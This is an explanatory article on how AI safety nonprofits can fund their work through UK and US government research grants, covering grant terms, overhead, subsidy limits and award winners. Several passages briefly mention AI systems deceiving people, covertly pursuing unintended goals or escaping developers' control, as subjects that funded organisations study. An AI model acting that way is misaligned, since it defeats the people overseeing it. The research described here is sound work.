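# Government research grants as a revenue source for AI safety nonprofits

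## What a government research grant is and why safety nonprofits want one

A government research grant is public money for a stated research project. A ministry, research council or agency awards it under an agreement that limits what the recipient may spend it on. Universities are the usual recipients, but some schemes are open to independent nonprofits, including those working on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

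Most of these nonprofits are small, and their work varies. FAR.AI, a Californian organisation founded in 2022, does technical research, for example on how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Others do policy research, such as GovAI, which grew from 11 researchers to 17 in 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). All of them have to pay salaries every month, mostly with money from philanthropic donors.

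### How a grant differs from other money

Foundations also call their awards grants, but much of what they give is closer to a gift. A government grant gives the recipient much less freedom to decide how to spend the money. *Funders*, the donor list of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, includes $22.7 million in general support from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch can spend this foundation money on anything that serves its mission, including rent or a project nobody had thought of when the money arrived.

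| Form of money | What the funder gets | When the money usually comes | If the plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government research grant | Research, usually public | In instalments, often after the spending | The funder must agree |
| Gift | Nothing beyond a report | At the start, or yearly | The organisation decides, within any limits the donor set |
| Service contract | Work that the client specified | On delivery or at milestones | Both sides renegotiate |
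| Prize | A result that already exists | After the result | The organisation decides |
| Investment | Part-ownership and a share of profits | At the start | Managers decide, answerable to investors |

In practice, the line between a gift and a grant is blurry. According to FAR.AI's 2024 tax return, available in the nonprofit database Siviq, donors had restricted $14.8 million of the organisation's $22.5 million in net assets to particular purposes or periods at the end of that year. A government typically adds detailed rules on which costs are allowed, and a right to inspect the books and take back money spent in breach of them.

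Under a service contract, the government is a customer. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) is the award notice for such a contract. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, wanted research and model tests for its AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It received 18 bids and scored them 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. Rethink Priorities UK, an arm of a research nonprofit, won the contract, which was worth £5 million, twice the first estimate. A bidder can include rent and even a surplus in its price, which a grant applicant usually cannot do. But the client decides what the work is and often owns it. FAR.AI tells clients in *We are committed to transparency* that it may sign confidentiality agreements and hand over the intellectual property in contract work, though it keeps the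 right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential.

A prize is little help with payroll, because the organisation has to fund its whole attempt itself and gets nothing if somebody else wins. A charity also has no shares to sell to investors. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for covert pursuit of unintended goals, left its nonprofit sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised a first round from investors and had to buy its own intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. Apollo still expects philanthropy to pay for part of its research.

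### Direct, indirect and full cost

Grant budgets divide costs into direct and indirect. Direct costs are those traceable to a single project, such as researchers' pay, computing and travel. Indirect costs, or overhead, support all of an organisation's projects and include rent, accounting, legal advice and management. A project's full cost is its direct costs plus its fair share of the indirect costs.

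An imaginary nonprofit, the example organisation, shows how this works. It has 12 staff and spends £2 million a year. It is planning a 12-month project that needs £250,000 of pay and £150,000 of computing and travel, so the direct costs are £400,000. The project's share of the indirect costs is £100,000, and the full cost is £500,000. (That overhead is 25% of the direct costs but 20% of the full cost. Both figures describe the same £100,000, so it is worth checking which one a funder means.)

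Suppose a funder pays direct costs only. The example organisation receives £400,000 and has to find another £100,000 elsewhere for overheads such as rent. For a single project, the grant is still a gain if a donor is already covering those overheads. But as grants replace gifts, less donor money is left to cover them. If the organisation funded its whole £2 million of work this way, it would end the year £400,000 short.

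The split between programme spending and overhead is not always clear in real accounts. FAR.AI reported $1.09 million of its $8.6 million spending in 2024, or about 13%, as management and general costs. But it counted nearly all of its $517,000 in premises costs as programme spending. Some of that is programme spending, because FAR.AI runs a co-working space for other researchers. A grant funder with its own definition of overhead could calculate a different percentage from the same accounts.

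### From call to close-out

A grant begins with a call, in which the funder announces what it wants to support, who may apply and how much they may ask for. The Alignment Project is an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 and made grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, so the example organisation's £500,000 project would have fitted within that range.

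Applicants then submit a research plan, a budget and evidence that their team can do the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. AISI announced the 60 winners in February 2026, seven months after the launch.

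After winning a grant, an organisation must sign an agreement with the funder before it receives any money. The agreement fixes the start and end dates, the approved budget, the reporting dates and the funder's rights, which may include ending the grant early. The grant usually does not cover costs from before the start date. Once work begins, the organisation has to keep records that tie each cost to the project, often including timesheets, and ask permission before it moves large sums from one budget heading to another.

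Then come the claims. Many public funders pay in arrears: the organisation spends the money, reports what it spent, and waits for repayment. If the example organisation claims every three months, it will have met three payrolls and spent about £125,000 at full cost before it can send its first claim. A charity with healthy reserves can absorb this, but one without them may need a loan or an advance. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research nonprofit in Berkeley, gives a sense of the proportions. Topos Institute's *FY24 Financial Statements* (2025) put its cash at $378,378 on 30 September 2024, when funders still owed it $296,206 in grants. (The figure does not separate public funders from private ones, and Topos also held $411,189 in investments.)

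Grantees must submit progress reports along with their claims, and they may be audited. In the United States, an organisation that spends more than a set amount of federal money in a year needs a Single Audit, which covers the whole organisation. Topos Institute's *FY24 Single Audit Reports* include a schedule of its federal spending, the auditor's tests of whether Topos followed the grant rules, a schedule for any "questioned costs" (spending that the rules may not allow) and management's plan for fixing problems.

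At close-out, the organisation files its final report and last claim, returns any unspent money, and keeps its records in case of a later audit. If the example organisation finishes its project for £460,000, a grant that covers full cost pays only £460,000, whereas a donor who had given £500,000 for general support would probably never ask about the other £40,000.

### Why nonprofits want it anyway

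The most concrete reason safety nonprofits want government grants is that they have so few donors. Epoch, for example, lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Since June 2022, about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million listed, or roughly 95%, came from Coefficient Giving. This total excludes a donation from Schmidt Sciences, which is listed without an amount. An organisation this dependent on one funder can be forced to close if that funder withdraws, even if its work is excellent.

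More philanthropic money may be coming, but its sources are not very independent. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of donations to two stock-market listings. If the new donors' wealth is in AI company shares, a slump in those shares would reduce donations to many safety nonprofits at once. Government grants are funded by tax revenue, which does not move with one industry's share prices, though they carry political risks.

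The second reason is that these nonprofits want independence from the companies whose products they study. They set different limits on industry money. Epoch does paid work for AI companies and asks for full editorial independence over anything publishable. FAR.AI caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its revenue. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models, and it no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading ones. It used to be less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an earlier fundraising appeal for METR, Barnes was open to gifts from individual employees within limits. Strict limits narrow a nonprofit's funding options, and Barnes also wrote that fundraising constrained METR's hiring, because it competes for staff with AI companies whose pay was rising rapidly.

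A government grant can still include money from AI companies. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among the backers. A nonprofit with a rule like METR's would have to check where the grant money came from. It is less clear whether government money makes an organisation freer in other ways.

The third reason is public standing. Winning a grant after expert review may reassure other funders, and working with officials brings a nonprofit closer to the people who make policy. Epoch gives a similar reason for preferring partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government. But a nonprofit can also get that contact through a contract or an unpaid advisory role, so this is the weakest of the three arguments for a grant in particular.

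Nonprofits can also spread the risk without government money. FAR.AI argued in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that diverse funding would help it get through changes in the funding climate. None of the five principal supporters it named was a government body.

### How much public money there is

Public funding is small compared with private giving. The Alignment Project's whole fund is £27 million, or about $36 million, spread over 60 projects. This conversion uses a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, implied by two figures for OpenAI's contribution to the project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts it at $7.5 million, and AISI puts it at £5.6 million.

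In July 2026 one nonprofit, Resolution, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution was then about a month old, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The base alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later.

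The grant is exceptional, but the donor's other spending has also grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, nearly ten times the Alignment Project's funding.

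So a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving wants to back has little financial reason to apply for a government grant. Other nonprofits have more reason to, because Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. The average Alignment Project grant was £450,000, which would have been about 7% of FAR.AI's spending in 2024 but is close to a quarter of the example organisation's annual spending.

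Published accounts suggest that few safety nonprofits have received much money from government grants. FAR.AI took in $24.3 million in 2024 and reported no government grants. It also earned $429,091 from its services without naming the payers, so it may have received some public money that way, but no more than 2% of its total income. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had income of $45.4 million in 2025. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* list $45.2 million of that as contributions, with no separate line for government money.

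Topos Institute is the exception. In the year to September 2023 it received $871,304 in government grants and contracts, or 44% of its income of just under $2 million, according to its *FY23 Financial Statements*. But Topos is primarily a mathematics institute. The link to AI safety that Longterm Wiki records is a January 2024 grant from the British research agency ARIA under its Safeguarded AI programme, after the period these accounts cover. The accounts therefore show that a small research nonprofit can get much of its income from government, but not that governments were paying for safety research.

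When governments do pay safety nonprofits, they are often buying services. METR gets "a small part" of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, and lists AISI among its supporters without giving an amount. Epoch has consulted for the same office and for DSIT. DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK was worth five times the largest grant the Alignment Project offered.

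## British grant programmes open to independent safety organisations

Three British public bodies fund the kind of research that safety nonprofits do. AISI has run three grant programmes since 2024, including the Alignment Project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, has two large programmes on AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) oversees the country's research councils and helped AISI run its first grant programme.

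AISI's rules became more generous to nonprofits with each programme. At first, a British organisation had to lead every project. The Challenge Fund then let nonprofits abroad apply in their own right, and the Alignment Project raised the maximum grant from £200,000 to £1 million.

| AISI programme | Opened | Grant size | Who could lead a project | Most it could pay towards the example organisation's £500,000 project |
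|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £200,000 | Organisations based in the UK | £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and nonprofits, in the UK or abroad | £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | £500,000, if AISI accepted every cost |

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

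AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, opened its first grant programme in October 2024. It covered "systemic" safety, which the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) contrasts with the safety of the models themselves. A researcher in model safety might test whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, while one in systemic safety might study what happens to a hospital or a court once its staff rely on chatbots, and how to make it more resilient. AISI wanted projects on problems two to five years ahead.

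Each project could receive up to £200,000 to spend over 12 months. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the initial budget at £4 million, enough for 20 maximum grants, and reported that it would grow to £8.5 million. AISI planned a second phase with larger grants, guided by what the first projects found.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* required the organisation holding the grant to be in the UK. It also had to be either already registered with UKRI as eligible for research funding, or a non-academic body that could lawfully receive a government subsidy and offered "an innovation or research environment of international standing". The second route helped small organisations that had never dealt with UKRI. The example organisation could have applied this way if it were British, but it would have had to persuade AISI that 12 people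 met this standard.

Foreign researchers could join as co-leads, but no more than 30% of a grant could go abroad. An American nonprofit could receive at most £60,000 from a £200,000 grant. The money would come from the British organisation, which had to vet its foreign partners.

Grantees kept the intellectual property they created. In return, they had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and, unless UKRI agreed otherwise, release any software under an open-source licence. Most safety nonprofits want to publish anyway, but an organisation that tests AI models might hesitate, because a test is less useful once developers can train their models on it.

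AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winning projects. Universities led or co-led 17 of them. The other three went to:

- the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study how AI-made disinformation could feed public disorder after a security incident
- Newton's Tree, for work on the oversight of language models in clinics
- the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, together with Emlyn Square, for work on AI in high-hazard industries.

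No organisation like FAR.AI or METR appears on the list. Nonprofits applied, but AISI did not publish how many, so it is hard to say whether many were rejected or few applied. Their absence may be partly because much of the money went to research on particular workplaces and industries, such as telecoms, self-driving vehicles and local government. Universities have specialists in these areas, while safety nonprofits more often study the AI models.

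### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund, which AISI launched in March 2025, was closer to what safety nonprofits already do. It covered cyberattacks, the misuse of AI, ways to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards, and AI failures in finance, healthcare and energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, researchers at universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. Winners would work with AISI's researchers, and some could also get computing power.

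AISI wanted to fund only research that would not happen without its money. If a foundation had already agreed to pay for the example organisation's project, the organisation could not honestly ask the Challenge Fund to pay for the same work. It could ask it to fund an extension of the project, such as testing more models.

The maximum grant of £200,000 would also cover less than half of this project. At full cost, the example organisation spends about £42,000 a month on it, so the grant would last just under five months. The organisation would have to shrink the project or find the other £300,000.

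*Grants* describes the fund as it was when applications were open and does not list any recipients. AISI later encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the Challenge Fund or the Systemic AI Safety Grants to apply to the Alignment Project.

### Who could enter the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project focused on two main questions: how developers can design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how people can stop a system from carrying out such actions when it attempts them. AISI also accepted non-technical proposals, including governance research, if they fitted these priorities.

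The fund opened with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder. The $12 million was only part of Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving that year, but the comparison suggests that the British fund was large for alignment research.

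*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, defines a nonprofit as a legal entity that exists for a collective, public or social benefit and has registered as such in its own country. A British charity qualifies, and so does a 501(c)(3), the usual form of tax-exempt charity in the United States. Applicants did not need a university partner or a British office, but they had to pass checks on their legal registration, their finances and the risk of fraud.

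Companies could apply too. Some of the private funders offered to invest in them in return for shares, while nonprofits and universities typically received grants. Apollo Research still belonged to its nonprofit sponsor when applications closed in September 2025, but it would probably have to apply as a company now.

The Alignment Project required lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole length of the grant, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This kept most PhD students from leading projects, since universities do not usually employ them, though they could join as collaborators. The rule would also be a problem for a young nonprofit staffed by volunteers and contractors. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and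 manage the grant. An established nonprofit could host such a researcher, but it would take on legal responsibility for the grant.

Losing the lead researcher is a related risk. AISI told academics that it would end the agreement if the applicant moved to another university during the project. It did not say what would happen if a nonprofit's lead researcher left for an AI company, so a nonprofit would do well to settle this before signing.

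AISI advised applicants to plan for four to six months if AISI was to fund the project directly, and for six to 24 months under the Alignment Project in general, though these were not strict limits. The example organisation's 12-month project is twice the maximum AISI recommended for its own grants. The organisation could argue for an exception, hope that another coalition member would take the project on, or propose only the first half, at a full cost of £250,000. Six months is little time to hire a researcher and get results, so short grants mainly suit nonprofits that already have the right people, although AISI let applicants include recruitment time in their plans.

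The grant paid for staff, computing, travel and some overhead. It did not pay for training or for equipment meant to outlast the project, so it was of little use to nonprofits that mainly teach newcomers to do safety research.

Grantees owned what they produced but gave the Alignment Project a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it could extend to others. This could be a drawback for a nonprofit that hopes to sell its tests later, but it hardly matters to one that wants governments to use its work. AISI said that the agreement was typically not negotiable and that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder. A nonprofit that values its independence would want those limits in writing before accepting the money.

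### The £315,000 subsidy limit

British subsidy law aims to stop public money from giving one business an unfair advantage over its competitors. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 lets public bodies give a business limited sums known as Minimal Financial Assistance. The Alignment Project applied this limit to any applicant that counted as an "enterprise", which could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in such grants over the last three financial years.

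Universities and nonprofits are generally exempt, but this depends on whether the organisation sells goods or services in a competitive market, not on its charitable status. The AI Security Institute gave the example of a research body that sells AI models, which may be an enterprise. A university that does basic research without commercial sales is not an enterprise.

Nonprofits that sell evaluations fall between these examples. FAR.AI and Epoch both do paid work for clients, and the 18 bids for DSIT's evaluation contract suggest a competitive market. A nonprofit that regularly bids for such work could struggle to argue that it sells nothing on a market.

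Suppose the example organisation starts selling safety tests and AISI decides that it is an enterprise. It may be ineligible if it has received £350,000 in Minimal Financial Assistance over the last three years, while £200,000 would be under the £315,000 limit. However, the £500,000 it wants for its new project exceeds the limit by itself. AISI's answers to applicants cover only grants already received, so the organisation should ask whether the new grant also counts. Gifts from foundations do not count, because the limit applies to public grants.

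The limit is therefore most likely to affect nonprofits that have built up an income of their own, as funders often recommend, and much less likely to affect those funded entirely by gifts.

### Who won Alignment Project grants

The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Announcements by AISI, the Canadian research charity CIFAR, Stanford University and the Toulouse School of Economics together describe ten of these projects. University researchers lead nine, and the tenth belongs to LawZero, an independent nonprofit. Because universities like to publicise their professors' grants, these ten are not a representative sample, and nonprofits could make up a larger share of all the winners.

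The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a verifier checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which makes their reasoning easier for people to inspect. LawZero also trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue aims of its own.

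Bengio also sits on the expert board that advises the Alignment Project on its research focus, as does Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The field is small, so the best-qualified advisers often have links to likely applicants. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and it assigned a separate panel to assess full proposals.

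The university projects come from a wide range of fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget, according to the UK AI Security Institute. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects: Ben Van Roy's mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and a study led by John Duchi of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports that Alex Smolin of Toulouse and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University won a grant to study how to design interactions between humans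 and AI.

Many of these researchers are economists, statisticians or physicists, because AISI wanted to attract experts who might never have considered alignment before. Most of them work at universities. An existing safety nonprofit could win a grant, but the fund's main purpose was not to support organisations already in the field.

The four Canadian projects follow the same pattern. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes grants of C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The money comes through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, and the researchers also get computing and expert support. Every project leader works at a Canadian university:

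- Zhijing Jin (Toronto) is using game theory to look for provable guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave.
- Linglong Kong (Alberta) is studying whether extra training can reliably correct bad behaviour that appears after a model's release, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards.
- Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) is generating simulated particle-physics data. Because researchers know the truth behind the data, they can check what a model has really learned from it.
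- Bei Jiang (Alberta) is adapting statistical tools for rare events to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect.

These grants are much smaller than the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. Not every applicant to an international coalition is eligible for every member's money. CIFAR paid for research in Canada, so an American or British nonprofit would have needed a different backer.

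The Alignment Project is now closed to applications. The UK AI Security Institute expects to run further grant programmes but describes them as "academic", so independent nonprofits may have fewer chances to apply.

### ARIA's two AI programmes

ARIA has £59 million for AI research in its Safeguarded AI programme and nearly £50 million in its Scaling Trust programme, together about four times the £27 million the Alignment Project had. Both programmes had rolling calls open as of ARIA's latest project lists. Rolling calls suit small nonprofits, which can apply when they have a good idea and time to write a proposal instead of dropping other work to meet a deadline.

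Safeguarded AI aims to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe to use for a particular job. Researchers first model the part of the world in which the system will act, such as a piece of critical infrastructure, then specify what the system must and must not do there. They try to prove, in a form a computer can check quickly, that the system will meet this specification within the model. Such a proof is only as good as the model, so much of the early work went into the mathematics of describing the world, including its uncertainties.

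Universities lead most projects in the programme's theory track, but ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists several recipients outside universities. Vanessa Kosoy worked on the learning theory of AI safety at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs had a project at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, and David Jaz Myers has one at Topos Research UK. ARIA marks the ALTER and Glasgow projects as closed and the Topos one as active.

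Two more recipients, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, appear as independent researchers. AISI would have wanted an employer to hold their grants. ARIA seems to care less about a recipient's institution, at least for theoretical work that needs little equipment.

Scaling Trust deals with AI agents that act for different people and have to cooperate securely. It funds one group of projects to build software tools and another to work on theory. Organisations outside universities lead four of the seven tool projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, and a fifth is a joint project of the University of Cambridge and the SINE Foundation. Organisations outside universities have a far higher share here than in the Systemic AI Safety Grants, but there are few projects, and some recipients, such as the manufacturing-data group Matta, are not safety organisations.

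Two of the projects are close to what AI safety nonprofits do. The RDI Foundation is developing and testing AI agents that look for weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, the rules computers follow to communicate securely. This resembles the work of organisations that measure dangerous abilities in AI models. The Institute for Decentralized AI is automating the design of rules for how agents interact.

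New teams can join Scaling Trust through the rolling call, and ARIA makes awards every quarter. ARIA expects everything to be open source by default. As with the Systemic AI Safety Grants, that could deter an organisation whose tests work only while they stay secret.

ARIA's main drawback for a safety nonprofit is that its programmes are so specific. ARIA has already chosen an approach and looks for people to build the missing pieces, whereas AISI described a broad problem and let applicants suggest ways to tackle it. Safeguarded AI has a track on how its tools would fit into society, which may suit some policy researchers. But a nonprofit that interviews regulators or tests chatbots for deception would have to change its plans considerably to fit either programme. ALTER and Topos Research UK were accepted because they already worked on the relevant mathematics.

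### UK Research and Innovation

UKRI funds research in every field, mostly through research councils such as the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It does not exclude nonprofits as a class. The AI Safety Institute named civil society organisations among the possible hosts for a UKRI-backed grant, alongside universities, businesses and government bodies. But a nonprofit must meet UKRI's standard eligibility requirements for organisations before it can lead a bid to a research council. The Systemic AI Safety Grants were unusual in offering a way around these requirements.

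A nonprofit that does not qualify for a grant can still work on someone else's, but its finances will depend heavily on its role. Under the Systemic AI Safety Grants, a "project partner" was expected to contribute money, staff time or other help, and could usually claim only minor costs such as travel. A subcontractor was paid for a specific piece of work. A nonprofit supplying model evaluations to a university, for instance, would want to be a subcontractor, because as a partner it might have to pay its own researchers.

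A university that subcontracts work to a nonprofit has to follow its own purchasing rules, so it may have to invite other bidders. The university holds the grant and deals with the funder, while the nonprofit negotiates with the university over who may use the results. For the nonprofit, this is closer to a service contract than to a research grant, and selling evaluations this way could count towards classifying it as an enterprise under subsidy law.

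## Grants from United States science agencies

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, started a programme on safe AI with help from Open Philanthropy. The programme, now closed, was the closest American counterpart to the Alignment Project, which opened two years later. Independent nonprofits could apply, but universities won the first round of grants. The other relevant science agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST works with many outside groups on AI, usually without paying them.

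### How NSF chooses projects and who can apply

Outside experts assess proposals to NSF on their intellectual merit (how much the project could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (how it could benefit society). Each proposal names a principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible for the work.

Most of the grant money goes to universities, but many calls for proposals also accept nonprofits. NSF's usual wording covers independent "research laboratories, professional societies and similar organizations" in the United States that are directly involved in research or education. FAR.AI should fit that description. A group that mainly campaigns would have more trouble qualifying, and a British nonprofit could not lead a proposal under this wording.

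NSF normally lets the applicant choose its principal investigator, who does not have to be a professor. But reviewers consider whether the team is qualified, and they are used to seeing academic papers and earlier grants as evidence. A safety researcher whose best work is in blog posts and evaluation reports has less of this evidence.

Some funding calls limit how many proposals one institution may submit. This mostly affects universities, where departments compete for the slots. Limits on how many proposals one person may join are harder on a small nonprofit, because the same few researchers would have to appear on every proposal.

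NSF had $8.75 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Granted AI's *NSF Is Offering $10–50 Million Per Year to Research Teams*. That was 3.4% less than in 2024, but the White House had proposed a cut of 57%. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's AI spending at more than $700 million a year. That is about 8% of its budget and roughly 20 times the Alignment Project's total funding, but very little of it is for safety.

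Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its public material. The new term covers all the AI research NSF supports, so its use is not a sign of new interest in the work of nonprofits that study the dangers of superhuman AI.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF announced the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023, in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the budget. A nonprofit that already depended on Open Philanthropy would therefore have diversified its income less with one of these awards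 than with a grant funded only by the government.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required applicants to define safety precisely for a whole system that contains machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. Applicants also had to state the conditions under which the system would be safe and explain how they would test this. The failures to be prevented included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the central worry of alignment research. NSF also welcomed new ways of inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

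NSF excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, which would have ruled out some of FAR.AI's work. It also wanted theories and methods that applied beyond specific problem instances. An organisation like METR, which mainly tests the latest models, would have needed to present its work as a new method of testing.

Awards went to either "Foundation" projects, which could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, or "Synergy" projects, which could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over up to four years. The example organisation's £500,000 project costs about $670,000, so it would have fitted the Foundation class if the organisation were American. Synergy projects also had to include experiments on a real learning-enabled system. A team that works with language models could probably have done this.

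The entry rules were fairly kind to small organisations:

- An institution could submit as many proposals as it liked.
- Applicants did not have to send a preliminary proposal or a letter of intent.
- NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing, so a rich university could not strengthen its bid by promising its own money.
- The call set no special limit on indirect costs.

The limits on individuals were much stricter. A researcher could take part in only one proposal per deadline, even as a paid consultant, and could hold a senior role on no more than two awards over the life of the programme. NSF also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from any involvement in a proposal, but not organisations funded by either of them.

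NSF made 11 first-round awards worth $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. None went to an independent nonprofit. Every recipient was a university except the Augusta University Research Institute, which shared a project with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln.

Most of the winners were working on robots, vehicles, power systems or the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to create rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software to prevent those failures. Only two of the 11 projects were clearly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard wanted mathematical assurances that such systems would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois worked on checking and enforcing safety limits on what AI systems generate.

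It is unclear whether safety nonprofits applied unsuccessfully or did not apply, as with Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants. The subject matter again favoured universities, whose engineering departments have spent decades working on the safety of control systems. NSF's demand for precise guarantees suited these departments better than researchers who study large language models, because such guarantees are much harder to give for those models.

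The second round, with a deadline in January 2024, supported similar work. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine computing with machinery, lists a George Mason University project on testing and repairing self-driving software. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records an award of $1,499,417, just under the maximum, for robots that help older people live at home. These two university awards do not rule out that a nonprofit won another.

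NSF had planned the programme for two years only, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now carries the label "archived".

### What NSF offers now

NSF does not appear to have replaced the programme with another call devoted to AI safety. A nonprofit can still propose work on robustness or interpretability to NSF's general computing programmes, but its proposal competes with those from every other area of computing research, and the reviewers may not consider safety especially urgent.

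One active NSF call, open to non-academic nonprofits, funds work on the security of open-source software. NSF expects to make about ten awards of up to $1.5 million each, with spending capped at $500,000 in the first year and $1 million in the second. The call could suit a nonprofit that maintains widely used open-source tools for testing AI models and wants to protect those tools from tampering. It would not fund research on whether the models are safe.

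The biggest change of 2026 is X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that NSF launched in May and intends to run over the next decade. NSF usually chooses a project and pays the institution that employs its researchers. In an interview, Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, described the initiative as betting on teams rather than projects (Ruiz, 2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*). NSF wants to let each team change its plans as it learns. Each selected team first gets about nine months to make some technical progress and work out what sort of laboratory it should be.

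The design looks promising for independent nonprofits. NSF wants full-time teams doing research that is hard to pursue through traditional grants and laboratories, and it pays them as they reach milestones. The idea came partly from Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The American Institute of Physics reported that Watney had proposed 25 independent laboratories, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years.

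AI safety is not among the topics for 2026, though. NSF began with quantum systems and added the last three in September: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". A team working on safe robots might fit under AI for physical systems, but one studying deception in chatbots would have to wait for a later topic, which might not suit it. Russell, who is in charge, does know the field, having helped to set up the government's AI testing centre at NIST.

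X-Labs awards are also too large for most safety nonprofits. Even $10 million a year, the bottom of Watney's range, is nearly four times the example organisation's total annual spending. Instead of a standard grant, NSF uses an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of federal award whose terms it negotiates with each team. Negotiation could get a nonprofit better terms than a standard grant, but it makes the offer hard to assess in advance. R&D World reported that officials at a June webinar answered most questions about eligibility, intellectual property and milestones with some version of "it depends". They had not yet written the selection criteria for the next phase, although the first proposals were due on 24 July.

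### Joining a university's proposal

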